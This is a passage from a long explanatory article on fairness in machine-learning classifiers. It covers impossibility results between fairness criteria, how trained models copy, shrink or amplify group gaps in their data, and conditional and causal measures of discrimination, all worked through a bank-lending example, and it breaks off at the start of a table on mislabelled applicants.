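| Equalized odds and equal positive predictive values | Only without false positives | 80% of creditworthy applicants accepted and nobody else |
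| Equalized odds and equal positive and negative predictive values | Only with perfect prediction | Every decision matches the label |
| Equal TPR and equal selection rates | Yes | TPR 80% in both groups; FPR 10% in A and 30% in B |
| Equal TPR and equal positive predictive values | Yes | TPR 80% in both groups; FPR 10% in A and 4.3% in B |
| Equal selection rates and equal positive predictive values | Yes | 27% selected in both groups; TPR 48% in A and 80% in B |

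Barr and colleagues also list perfect prediction as an exception to the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds. That must be a mistake, since a perfect classifier reproduces any gap between the groups' base rates, which violates statistical parity.

### The same conflict for scores

Many classifiers first produce a score, such as a 70% chance of repayment, and somebody then decides which scores are high enough. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on such scores:

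- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% have the positive label, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the positive label have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people with the negative label have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions apply equalized odds to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

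The proof is short enough to do with the bank's numbers. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let y be the average score of creditworthy applicants and x the average score of the others. By the balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, so:

group A: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

group B: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that every creditworthy applicant scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as a score, which satisfies all three conditions but doesn't help the bank distinguish creditworthy applicants from the rest.

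Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies however the score is produced, so a loan officer who estimates probabilities by hand faces the same limit.

Later work has examined whether the conflict requires full calibration. McNamara shows that it arises whenever an imperfect model's gap in average scores equals the data gap, which is a weaker condition than calibration. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for "base rate tracking", which is also weaker than calibration. But *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) relaxes calibration differently, to a condition called "spanning", which is compatible with equalized odds outside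 trivial cases. A developer who wants only some of the properties of calibration may therefore still be able to satisfy equalized odds.

### One threshold for both groups

The usual way to turn a score into a decision is to set one threshold for everybody. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of a bank that refuses loans to everyone whose estimated risk of default is too high. The threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a default costs the bank three times what it earns on a good loan, it should lend to anyone with more than a 75% chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to.

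A single threshold treats people with the same score alike, but it generally produces unequal error rates when the groups contain different mixes of people. In an example from Barr and colleagues, professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs have 10%. The classifier rates every professional as high risk and every amateur as low risk. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs.

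In the mostly professional group, 19 people do not reoffend, 10 of them professionals. The classifier rates those 10 as high risk, so the false positive rate is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%. In the mostly amateur group, 91 people do not reoffend and only one is a professional, so the false positive rate is 1%. The false negative rate is 1% in the mostly professional group and 53% in the mostly amateur group. Yet each rating is right 90% of the time in both groups, and the classifier gives professionals the same rating in both.

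The same thing happens in lending. Suppose applicants with strong credit files have a 70% chance of repaying and those with weak files have a 20% chance. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B have strong files, the base rates of repayment are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. A bank that accepts only strong files then accepts 84% of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 47% of those in group B. The other 53% of creditworthy applicants in group B have weak files, and the score can't distinguish them from applicants with weak files who won't repay.

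### Do unequal error rates show unfair treatment?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a gap in error rates between groups does not show that a procedure is unfair. Long imagines a course with two sections of 30 students and a grader whose Bs are right 80% of the time in both. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A, and the grader wrongly gives a B to two of them (10%). In Section 2, only 10 papers deserve an A, and the grader wrongly gives a B to four of them (40%). A student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B complains that their risk was four times as high. Long replies that moving to Section 1 would not have helped, because the same grader would have applied the same standard to the same paper. On Long's view, people who have no reason to wish they were in the other group cannot complain that the procedure is unfair to their own.

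Long's figures don't fit the argument perfectly, because an A from this grader is right 90% of the time in Section 1 and 60% of the time in Section 2. The student might therefore suspect that the sections differ in more than their mix of papers. The example of the thieves fits better, because both ratings are equally reliable in both groups. Under a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate usually has the higher false positive rate. Long writes that this is necessarily so, but there are exceptions. Suppose the threshold is 70% and everyone in one group has a 60% risk. That group has a base rate of 60% and no false positives. If half of a second group has an 80% risk and the other half has none, its base rate is only 40%, but its false positive rate is 17%.

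Long also argues that when a score is calibrated and base rates differ, closing the gap in false positive rates generally requires different thresholds for different groups. Suppose a programme gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. In Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, so equalizing the false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants. Some of them would then get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got the money.

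The reply to Long is that the people the classifier gets wrong are still harmed. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people with the negative label in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". McNamara describes the mechanism as stereotyping, which most harms people unlike the rest of their group, such as someone who would not reoffend but belongs to a group in which many do. Long accepts part of this. If many people in one community are jailed needlessly, the harm may compound, and that could justify a higher threshold for detaining people from that community. But the reason for the higher threshold would be the greater harm, not a goal of equal error rates.

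Long is right that unequal error rates alone don't show that anyone applied a different standard, but they do show who would gain most from better information. In the lending example, more than half of group B's creditworthy applicants are refused because their files look weak, and a different threshold couldn't admit them without also admitting many people who won't repay. With records of rent payments, the lender might be able to tell which applicants will repay.

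Unequal error rates can also come from how closely each group is policed, rather than from the mix of people in it. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models a risk tool that counts markers such as past arrests, for two groups with identical base rates of violence. Police watch one group more closely, so its non-violent members collect more markers. Suppose there are three independent markers and the tool flags anyone with at least two. If a non-violent person has a 20% chance of each marker in one group and 40% in the other, the false positive rates are 10% and 35%. An auditor can distinguish this case from the thieves example by checking predictive values, which are equal in that example but lower here for the closely watched group. The check works only if the labels are accurate, and heavier policing can distort those too.

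## Does a trained classifier copy, shrink or enlarge the gap in its data?

If a classifier has the same error rates in both groups, the gap in its predictions is smaller than the gap in its data, unless it makes no errors. Trained classifiers seldom have exactly equal error rates, so the prediction gap can also match or exceed the data gap. Researchers call a larger prediction gap in the same direction as the data gap bias amplification.

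What happens depends on whom the classifier gets wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive a formula for this. They study the automated marking of school science tests, but the algebra works for any yes-or-no decision. A group's selection rate differs from its base rate only because of errors: each false positive adds someone to the accepted, and each false negative removes someone. If FP and FN are the false positives and false negatives as shares of the whole group, then:

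selection rate − base rate = FP − FN

Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives:

prediction gap − data gap = (FP of A − FP of B) + (FN of B − FN of A)

The bank's false positives are 5% of group A (30 of 600) and 7% of group B (28 of 400). Its false negatives are 10% of A and 6% of B. So:

0.14 − 0.20 = (0.05 − 0.07) + (0.06 − 0.10) = −0.02 − 0.04 = −0.06

These shares are fractions of the whole group, while the error rates in the earlier sections are fractions of the people with a given label. The bank's false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but a larger share of group B is not creditworthy, so group B has more false positives per applicant. The classifier would have to accept fewer applicants from group B to enlarge the gap. If it accepted only 72 of B's 120 creditworthy applicants and 14 of the other 280, false negatives would be 12% of group B, false positives would be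 3.5%, and the prediction gap would be 23.5 points.

The formula also limits how much the prediction gap can differ from the data gap. If a classifier is wrong about 5% of a group, that group's selection rate can be at most 5 points from its base rate. The two gaps can therefore differ by at most the sum of the two groups' error rates. For the bank, that limit is 15 + 13 = 28 points, and the actual difference is 6.

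### How a threshold changes the gap

Suppose the inputs contain no information about applicants except their group, and the base rates are 60% in group A and 40% in group B, a data gap of 20 points. The most accurate rule accepts everyone in group A, because each of them is more likely than not to be creditworthy, and refuses everyone in group B, so the prediction gap is 100 points. If the base rates are 30% and 10%, the data gap is still 20 points, but the most accurate rule refuses everyone and the prediction gap is zero.

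A calibrated score wouldn't enlarge the gap. It would give everyone in the first example a score of 60% or 40%, depending on their group, so the average scores would differ by 20 points, as in the data. The gap grows to 100 points when the bank uses those scores to accept everyone in group A and nobody in group B. The bank could keep the gap at 20 points by accepting a random 60% of group A and 40% of group B, but then only 52% of its decisions would be right instead of 60%, so a developer who rewards accuracy alone favors the 100-point gap.

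A classifier can enlarge the gap even when it isn't given each person's group. In the earlier example of strong and weak credit files, the bank accepted 60% of group A and 20% of group B, so the prediction gap was 40 points, twice the gap in the data.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same mechanism without groups. It defines bias amplification as predicting the more common class more often than it occurs. The paper considers the most accurate classifier possible when the inputs in each class follow a bell curve. How much this classifier overpredicts the more common class depends on how common that class is and how far apart the centres of the curves are. If 75% of people have the more common label and the centres are half a standard deviation apart, the classifier predicts that label about 99% of the time. In a real dataset on drug consumption,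 where 78% of people had the more common label, a classifier of this type predicted it for about 90%.

Their formula applies to each group separately, assuming the classifier has access to group membership. The table gives the resulting prediction gaps in percentage points. The data gap is always 20 points.

| Distance between the curves (standard deviations) | Base rates 60% and 40% | Base rates 30% and 10% |
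|---|---|---|
| 0 (useless inputs) | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 35 | 16 |
| 2 | 23 | 21 |
| Perfect separation | 20 | 20 |

When the inputs predict the label well, the gap in the classifier's predictions is close to the gap in its data, whatever the base rates. When they predict it poorly, the prediction gap can be almost any size, depending on which side of the threshold each group's base rate falls on.

### Too few examples from one group

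Thresholds affect even the best possible classifier. Real classifiers also make mistakes that more data or longer training would remove, and most of these mistakes can affect one group.

A learning algorithm usually minimises the average error over all its training examples, so a group with few examples has little influence on the result. Wang and colleagues studied this with short science answers from Californian eighth-graders, which human raters had marked 0, 1 or 2. Across the test's questions, a median of only 3.76% of students still learning English got the top mark. For five questions with about 200,000 answers each, the researchers imitated a small exam by keeping only 1% of the training data, or about 1,400 answers per question. Judging by the proportions in the full data, only 5 to 26 of these were top-scoring answers by English learners.

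Wang and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model, to predict the marks. On all five questions, the gap in top marks between English learners and other students was wider in the predictions than in the data, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points (3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the data). The researchers suggest that the model had learned to treat the style of fluent speakers as a sign of a good answer.

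If scarcity is the cause, adding examples should help. When the researchers added 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners, amplification fell on four of the five questions, though on one of the four it fell only from 1.35 points to 1.31. On the fifth it rose slightly, from 1.6 to 1.7. They got similar results, with a larger improvement on some questions, using 20 artificial answers, which GPT-4o made by rewriting other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners.

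So scarcity probably explains part of the amplification, but the additions changed the results by about as much as the results varied between training runs. The effect was also small for such an extreme shortage of data, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would persist with the other 99% of the training answers.

*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why training itself favours the majority. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, each reducing the total error, which is the majority's error plus the minority's. If the minority's part is small, almost any step that reduces the total also reduces the majority's error, and the model first approaches what it would have learned from the majority alone. It then moves towards a model that also fits the minority, but in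 tiny steps, so this can take a long time.

They illustrate this with a model that has a single parameter, x. The majority's error is x²/2, which is smallest at x = 0. The minority's error is δ(x − c)²/2, which is smallest at x = c, where δ is a small number that represents the imbalance. The total error is smallest at:

x = δc ÷ (1 + δ)

With δ = 0.01, that is about 1% of the way from the majority's best value to the minority's. Longer training can't help the minority much here, because the same number must be used for both groups. A large network has enough parameters to fit both, so the length of training matters more.

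In one experiment by Bachoc and colleagues, a network learned to predict income from the US census records called Adult. Women with high incomes made up 3% of the training set, and the network took about five times as long to reach 90% accuracy on them as to reach 90% overall. Bachoc and colleagues measured accuracy on the training data, not the prediction gap. But if a developer stops training at 90% overall accuracy, the model will still wrongly predict low incomes for many of these women, and those errors widen the gap between men and women.

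Leino and colleagues found that logistic regression trained by gradient descent on few examples gives too much weight to inputs only weakly related to the label. A single such input has little effect, but when many point towards the same class, their effects add up. In artificial data with two equally common classes, the classifier overpredicted the class that had more weak inputs pointing to it. The skew grew with the number of weak inputs and shrank with more training data.

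The most accurate classifier for those data has no skew, so removing the skew need not reduce accuracy. By deleting selected weak features, Leino and colleagues removed 95% of the skew from a network that labelled photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or not. They didn't measure gaps between groups, but the effect could easily occur at a bank whose records contain dozens of inputs, each weakly related to both repayment and the applicant's group. Together, the overweighted inputs would act much like the missing group column.

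### When the group is easier to learn than the label

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built datasets in which they could set the data gap. They took small photographs of objects and animals, put half of the categories in a "positive" class and half in a "negative" one, and inverted the colors of some images. The two groups were the inverted images and the normal ones. In one version they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so the base rate was 80% for normal images and 20% for inverted ones, a data gap of 60 percentage points.

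A network can easily detect whether an image is inverted, but takes longer to learn to recognise what the image shows. Early in training, the network relied heavily on the inversion. It soon became accurate on images whose class was usual for their group, but it was mostly wrong about the rest and strongly amplified the gap. The amplification decreased as the network learned to recognise the objects.

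The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted and the groups depended on what the image showed. Early in training, the prediction gap was smaller than the data gap. They also blended pairs of pictures, with one picture showing the group and the other the class. The network shrank the gap when the class was easier to see and enlarged it when the group was much easier to see.

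This is the most convincing evidence for any of the causes, because the researchers changed one thing at a time and the effect reversed when they reversed the cause. But the setting is artificial. No real record shows a person's sex or ethnicity as clearly as inversion marks an image, although the "husband" and "wife" values in the Adult census data come close.

Amplification also depended on the size of the network. Small networks amplified the gap, presumably because they could learn only the easy signal, and very large networks amplified it more than mid-sized ones. Minimising amplification took more regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) than maximising accuracy did, so a developer may have to choose between the two.

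Hall and colleagues also found less amplification with very small training sets, which seems to contradict the results on English learners, but the experiments differ. They reduced both groups in proportion, and with very little data their network may not have learned even the link between group and class. BERT had already learned a great deal of English before training on the test answers, and English learners with top marks were rare in training sets of every size.

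The two papers' measures differ by a factor of two. Hall and colleagues average the changes in prediction rates over both groups and both classes. With two groups and two classes, this average is half the difference between the prediction gap and the data gap, so the bank would score −0.03 instead of −0.06.

### Are the two gaps independent?

Liu and colleagues concluded from tests on real datasets that a model's discrimination is independent of the discrimination in its training data. They used the Adult data, a Canadian census, the German credit records and a set of defendants labelled with their COMPAS risk scores. On each dataset they trained five common types of classifier: a decision tree, a Bayesian network, a neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

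Their measure refines the prediction gap. They first sorted people into strata by explanatory variables, which are characteristics, such as occupation, that they accepted as legitimate reasons for different outcomes. They then calculated the gap in each stratum, averaged the gaps, weighting larger strata more heavily, and reported the protected attribute with the largest average.

No classifier enlarged the average gap on the Adult or Canadian data. On the Adult data this gap was 0.174 in the labels and 0.15 to 0.16 in the predictions of all five classifiers. On the Canadian data it was 0.23 in the labels and between 0.00 and 0.18 in the predictions. With logistic regression, the gap fell from 0.10 in the labels to 0.02 in the predictions on the German data, and from 0.09 to 0.01 on the COMPAS data.

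The average gap fell slightly, from 0.174 in the Adult labels to about 0.15 in the classifiers' predictions, but the gaps within strata changed much more. In the labels, every stratum had a gap above 0.05. In the predictions, strata with about two thirds of the people had gaps below 0.05, while the rest had an average gap of nearly 0.5, so the classifiers made discrimination much worse for about a third of the people. Thresholding would produce this pattern, because a classifier that gives nearly everyone in one stratum the same answer closes the gap there, while in another stratum it can put most men on one side of the threshold and most women on the other.

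Some of the zeros have a simpler cause. Liu and colleagues found that the support vector machine for the German data had approved everybody, which leaves no gap but is useless to a lender. They give the same explanation for the Canadian data, but it can't be right there, because that classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.69, and one that gives everyone the same answer has 0.50. It may have relied only on explanatory variables, in which case everyone in a stratum gets the same prediction and the stratified gap is zero by construction.

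In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the original labels with the output of a method by Calders and Verwer that is meant to remove the gap between the sexes. They then trained the same five types of classifier on the new labels and compared men and women overall rather than within strata.

| Dataset | Gap in the new labels | Bayesian network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Support vector machine |
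|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.007 | 0.248 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.105 |
| Canadian census | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| German credit | 0.141 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| COMPAS scores | 0.097 | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 0.099 |

In the Adult row, the new labels were almost at parity but the classifiers still had gaps of 9 to 25 points, so correcting the labels may not be enough to remove a classifier's gap. One likely reason is that the Calders and Verwer method reaches parity by treating men and women with otherwise similar records differently. A classifier that does not fully learn this difference in treatment will bring back some of the old gap. Hall and colleagues saw no amplification when their data had no gap, but in their images only the class was related to the group, whereas in the census many inputs are.

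Liu and colleagues also try to prove that the gap in a classifier's predictions is independent of the gap in its data. They describe an imperfect classifier that is supposed to have a prediction gap of 1 whatever the labels are. The counts they print do not give a gap of 1, but a classifier that accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other has that gap on any dataset. This example shows that the data gap doesn't determine the prediction gap, but the two could still tend to rise and fall together.

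Their own results suggest that the gaps are related. With logistic regression on the original labels, the four prediction gaps (0.18, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.01) have the same order as the four data gaps (0.23, 0.17, 0.10 and 0.09). Four datasets are weak evidence, but in the experiment with new labels, the prediction gaps were also within about 0.01 of the data gap on both the Canadian and the COMPAS data. The limit derived from the error shares also holds for every classifier, so if a model misclassifies 2% of each group, its prediction gap can't differ from the data gap by more than 4 percentage points.

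"Independent" is therefore too strong, and it could do harm if a bank took it to mean that the gap in its records doesn't matter. The figures for the original labels also come from models tested on their own training data. Models tend to make fewer errors on records they have already seen, so the two gaps might differ more for new applicants.

### Amplification measured as a ratio

Another study of COMPAS concludes the opposite, that models generally worsen the bias in their data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, trained a logistic regression on defendants' records and calculated an impact ratio between black defendants and everyone else. The ratio fell from 0.4821 in the data to 0.3755 in the predictions, and for Hispanic defendants it fell from 0.5912 to 0.5159.

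The article reports the first change as an amplification of 20.58%. That figure is the growth in the ratio's distance from 1:

(0.6245 − 0.5179) ÷ 0.5179 = 20.58%

The ratio itself fell by 22.1%. Its inverse rose from 2.07 to 2.66, or about 28%, a figure the article also gives. All three percentages describe the same pair of numbers, so each is hard to interpret without its formula. The article also states that 79.42% of the bias in the output comes from the dataset and 20.58% from the model, but this treats growth as a share of the total. The model's share of the final distance from 1 is 0.1066 ÷ 0.6245, or 17%.

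A more serious problem is that the ratio seems to compare rates of the unfavourable outcome, although the article describes it as a comparison of favourable outcomes and sets it against the 80% rule. According to a footnote, black defendants were 2.07 times as likely to be classified as high risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. This affects the conclusion, because a ratio between rates of a rare outcome can worsen while the difference between them shrinks. Suppose 50% of black defendants and 24% of the others are high risk in the data, and a model predicts high risk for only 40% and 15%. The ratio falls from 0.48 to 0.375, much as in the study, but the difference narrows from 26 points to 25. The two ratios alone therefore don't show whether the COMPAS model increased the difference between the groups' rates.

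The labels were also COMPAS's own risk scores, split into high and low, rather than records of who was rearrested, so the experiment shows what happened when one model learned to imitate another. McNamara's logistic regression, which did predict reoffending, closely reproduced the gap in its data. That is expected when the gap is measured in average scores, without a threshold.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute the amplification to label bias, meaning errors in the recorded labels that fall more heavily on one group. They argue that a model that maximises accuracy on biased labels will rely on traits that correlate with being black, so most models used for decisions should be more biased than their data. As evidence from another field, they cite a study of US mortgage applications, co-written by Khern-am-nuai, in which a model trained on past approvals increased the bias by over 13%.

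The argument gives a reason to expect a model to reproduce a gap in biased labels, but not to enlarge it. A perfect model copies the gap in its labels, whether they are biased or not. A model enlarges the gap only if its errors favour one group over the other, and label bias alone doesn't cause such errors. Liu and colleagues' classifiers mostly had smaller average gaps than the original labels, including labels from the same COMPAS system. The prediction that most models will amplify bias goes well beyond the evidence.

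### Language models

A user can describe an applicant to a newer language model and ask for a decision without training the model on a particular dataset. This makes it less clear which data gap to compare the predictions with, because the model was trained on a vast amount of text, while the user may have a small table of labels that was not used to train the model.

Researchers have also used "amplification" in different senses. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compares two differences between patient groups: how strongly a model trained on clinical notes associates certain words with each group, and how often those words appear in notes about each group. It counts a result as amplification when the two differences point in opposite directions, on the grounds that the bias must then come from the model and not from the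 text. Under the definition used for classifiers, that would be a reversal of the data gap. A model that doubled an existing difference would not count as amplifying it under the paper's definition.

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested five language models that predicted whether students would pass a course, with prompts that told them to favour one sex. On mathematics data in which girls passed more often, an instruction to favour girls had more effect than one to favour boys, with average bias scores of 0.246 and 0.095. On data about Portuguese classes, in which boys passed more often, the instruction to favour boys had more effect. The models mostly became more lenient towards the favoured sex, which adds false positives for that group in the formula, rather than harsher towards the other, which would add false negatives.

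The pattern fits the idea that a model exaggerates a difference more readily when the data already contain one in the same direction. But it rests on two datasets, and the bias came from the prompts. Neither study measures whether, without such prompts, the gap in a language model's predictions is larger than the gap in the data for the same records. Wang and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it used a much older model trained directly on the labels.

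A bank can measure whether its classifier copies, shrinks or enlarges the gap without knowing the cause, by counting false positives and false negatives separately for each group among labelled applicants who were not in the training data. If group B has unusually many false negatives, the bank can look for creditworthy applicants whom the training data underrepresent. If the errors cluster just below the acceptance threshold, more data of the same kind may not help, and the bank would do better to look for more informative inputs.

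## How much of a measured gap is discrimination?

Counting errors shows the bank how its classifier turned a 20-point gap in the data into a 14-point gap in its predictions, but not how much of either gap is discrimination. A raw gap overstates discrimination if the groups differ in ways that legitimately affect lending. Wrong labels can make a measure understate discrimination. If the records list creditworthy people in group B as bad risks, any measure that relies on those records will count refusing them as correct.

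### Comparing like with like

In autumn 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives admission rates for some of the departments, and women had the higher rate in all but two of them. The overall gap arose because men and women tended to apply to different departments. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population disappears or reverses within its parts.

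A conditional measure tries to avoid this problem by comparing only people with the same value of an explanatory variable. Suppose the bank accepts type of employment as a legitimate reason for different outcomes, and its decisions divide like this:

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 234 of 360 (65%) | 88 of 160 (55%) | 10 |
| Temporary job | 36 of 240 (15%) | 36 of 240 (15%) | 0 |
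| Everyone | 270 of 600 (45%) | 124 of 400 (31%) | 14 |

Conditional statistical parity requires a gap of zero in every row except the last. The weighted average that Liu and colleagues use reduces the strata (here, the two types of employment) to a single number:

stratified gap = sum over strata of (share of applicants in the stratum × gap in the stratum)

For the bank, this is 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 0 = 5.2 points.

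The unexplained difference, another measure in Žliobaitė's survey, starts from the raw gap and subtracts the part that the explanatory variable accounts for:

explained difference = sum over strata of [reference rate × (share of A in the stratum − share of B in the stratum)]

unexplained difference = prediction gap − explained difference

The reference rate is the rate at which the bank should accept people in that stratum. The paper that proposed the measure recommends averaging the two groups' rates, which gives 60% for permanent jobs and 15% for temporary ones. Since 60% of group A and 40% of group B have permanent jobs, the explained difference is 0.60 × 0.20 − 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. That leaves 5 of the 14 points unexplained.

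The unexplained difference depends a little on the choice of reference rate. It is 4 points if the right rate for people with permanent jobs is group A's 65%, and 6 points if it is group B's 55%. With the recommended average, the unexplained difference is also a weighted average of the gaps within strata. It differs from the stratified gap only because it gives the two groups equal weight whatever their size.

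Legal scholars have proposed a version called conditional demographic disparity. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) defines a model as fair by this measure if, in each stratum, the disadvantaged group makes up the same share of the accepted as of the refused. Among the bank's applicants with permanent jobs, group B makes up 27% of the accepted and 36% of the refused. Among those with temporary jobs, it makes up half of both. The two shares are equal exactly when the groups' selection rates are equal, so a model that is fair by this measure also satisfies conditional statistical parity, and vice versa.

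### When strata disagree

An average over strata can hide as much as a raw gap does. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented table of 125 people, in which men and women are equally likely to have a high income until one separates the public and private sectors:

| | Women with high income | Men with high income | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) | 0 |
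| One sector | 9 of 29 (31%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 0.22 |
| The other sector | 1 of 21 (5%) | 12 of 42 (29%) | −0.24 |

The paper uses the table to show that context changes the level of discrimination, but its stratified score would be about −0.01, because the gaps in the two sectors nearly cancel. A woman in the second sector, where one woman in 21 has a high income, would learn nothing from either total. Averaging the absolute gaps gives 0.23, which describes these people better, but in small strata this average would also count chance differences as discrimination.

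Liu and colleagues prove that a classifier can pass a test on the whole population and fail it on the parts, or pass on the parts and fail on the whole. In their extreme case, the population has no overall gap, but its two halves have gaps of 1 and −1. For the reverse, suppose the bank accepted 60% of everyone with a permanent job and 15% of everyone with a temporary one. Neither stratum would have a gap, but the overall gap would be 9 points. An auditor therefore needs the table as well as the average.

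### Which explanations count

Liu and colleagues found that the average score fell on all four of their real datasets as they used more explanatory variables. They consider this reasonable, since more variables can justify more of the difference. But some of the fall may be an artefact. If everyone in a stratum belongs to the same group, there is nobody to compare them with, so the formula sets the gap to zero. Such strata become more common as the divisions get finer. The paper lists 18 explanatory variables with two values each for the German credit data, which allows 262,144 combinations for 1,000 people.

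The strata that do contain both groups can be tiny, which makes their scores erratic. One stratum in the German data held five people. All three from one group had the favourable label and neither of the two from the other group did, so the stratum scored 1, the highest possible score. Among the COMPAS records, a stratum of 11 people scored 0.778.

One remedy is to combine many variables into one. Žliobaitė describes researchers who used people's other characteristics in a logistic regression to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the protected group. They then sorted people into five ranges of this probability and measured the gap in each. It is much easier to get enough people in each of five strata than in each of thousands, but the method treats every input to the regression as a legitimate explanation for the gap.

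Another of Liu and colleagues' results shows how large that concession is. They prove that a model is non-discriminatory if its only inputs are explanatory variables. This follows from the definition, since everyone in a stratum gets the same prediction, so we learn nothing about the model from it. If an auditor admits ZIP code as an explanatory variable, a bank that refuses everyone in a black neighbourhood gets a perfect score. For the German data, Liu and colleagues list sex itself as explanatory, alongside savings and credit history, so by their measure a lender that accepted only men would be free of discrimination.

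How much of the gap counts as discrimination therefore depends on which variables the auditor accepts as legitimate explanations, and statistics can't settle that. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a variable is legitimate if it can be justified on ethical grounds, legal grounds or both. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* leaves the choice to legal and domain experts, and cites a proposal that courts should make it case by case. Litigants will try to influence the choice. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a study of EU case law, reports an Advocate General's warning that requiring statistics could lead to a "battle of numbers", which would favour whichever side could produce the more convincing figures.

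The bank could rule out the worst explanatory variables by checking whether each one predicts repayment and whether it could itself result from discrimination. If local employers offer people in group B only temporary contracts because of their ethnicity, the 9 explained points also result from discrimination, though by the employers rather than the bank. The problem is more serious when the decision-maker controls the variable. For example, if an employer discriminates by refusing to promote women, it will find no gap when it compares pay only within job grades.

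Conditional measures also require knowing who belongs to which group. Lenders often don't record race, so auditors estimate it and use the estimate in a regression, a model that predicts the outcome from group and explanatory variables together. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that using estimated race systematically shrinks the estimated disparities, even when most of the guesses are right, and can also produce disparities where none exist. The bank's raw gap of 14 points shrinks too when group membership is guessed. If an auditor guesses the group correctly for 90% of applicants in each group, and the mistakes are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the people labelled A have a selection rate of 44% and those labelled B have a rate of 33%, so the auditor would report a gap of 11 points.

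### Causal measures

One can also define discrimination as an effect: how much would outcomes change if people belonged to the other group? Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, make this precise. They imagine setting everyone's protected attribute to one value, then setting it to the other, and subtract the two resulting rates of favourable outcomes. Nobody can run that experiment, so they derive the answer from ordinary data with the help of some assumptions:

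- Causes do not run in circles.
- The unrecorded influences on different variables are independent of one another.
- Nothing else in the model influences which group a person belongs to.
- Every effect of the group on the outcome counts as discrimination, including effects that run through education or occupation.

Under these assumptions, they prove that the causal measure equals the ordinary difference between the groups' rates, which for the bank is the same 14 points as before. If nothing influences both an applicant's group and the bank's decision, comparing A with B is like comparing the two arms of a randomised experiment, so the whole difference must be an effect of the group.

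The theorem is useful mainly for identifying when the raw gap is the wrong measure. If the protected attribute is marital status, for instance, age affects both marital status and credit history, so part of the gap between married and single applicants is due to age. The last assumption also fails if some routes from group to outcome are acceptable. An auditor who accepts the route through type of employment would measure only the remaining effect. In the bank's table, that effect is 10 points for people with permanent jobs and zero for the rest, provided that no unrecorded factor influences both jobs and decisions.

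Deciding which routes are acceptable is the same judgement as deciding which variables are explanatory. A causal diagram helps because the auditor has to state what causes what, which would have exposed the problem with the employer's job grades. But those causal claims are hard to check, and two auditors with different diagrams can get different answers from the same records.

A measure that looks causal can closely follow the raw gap. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how far the inputs that stand in for a protected attribute shift each person's score. On the Adult census data, these inputs raised men's scores by an average of 7.49 points and lowered women's by 7.95, a difference of 15.4 points, while selection rates differed by 17 percentage points. The paper reasonably treats this similarity as evidence that its individual estimates are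 faithful to the group disparity. But if some of the inputs are legitimate grounds for a decision, the audit overstates discrimination just as the raw gap does.

### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. The bank's records list 120 of group B's 400 applicants as creditworthy. Suppose that 200 are actually creditworthy: those 120 and another 80, or 40% of the 200, whom the records wrongly list as not creditworthy. Suppose also that the classifier accepts these 80 at the same 10% rate as everyone else recorded as not creditworthy, and that group A's labels are correct.

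| Group B | Applicants | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
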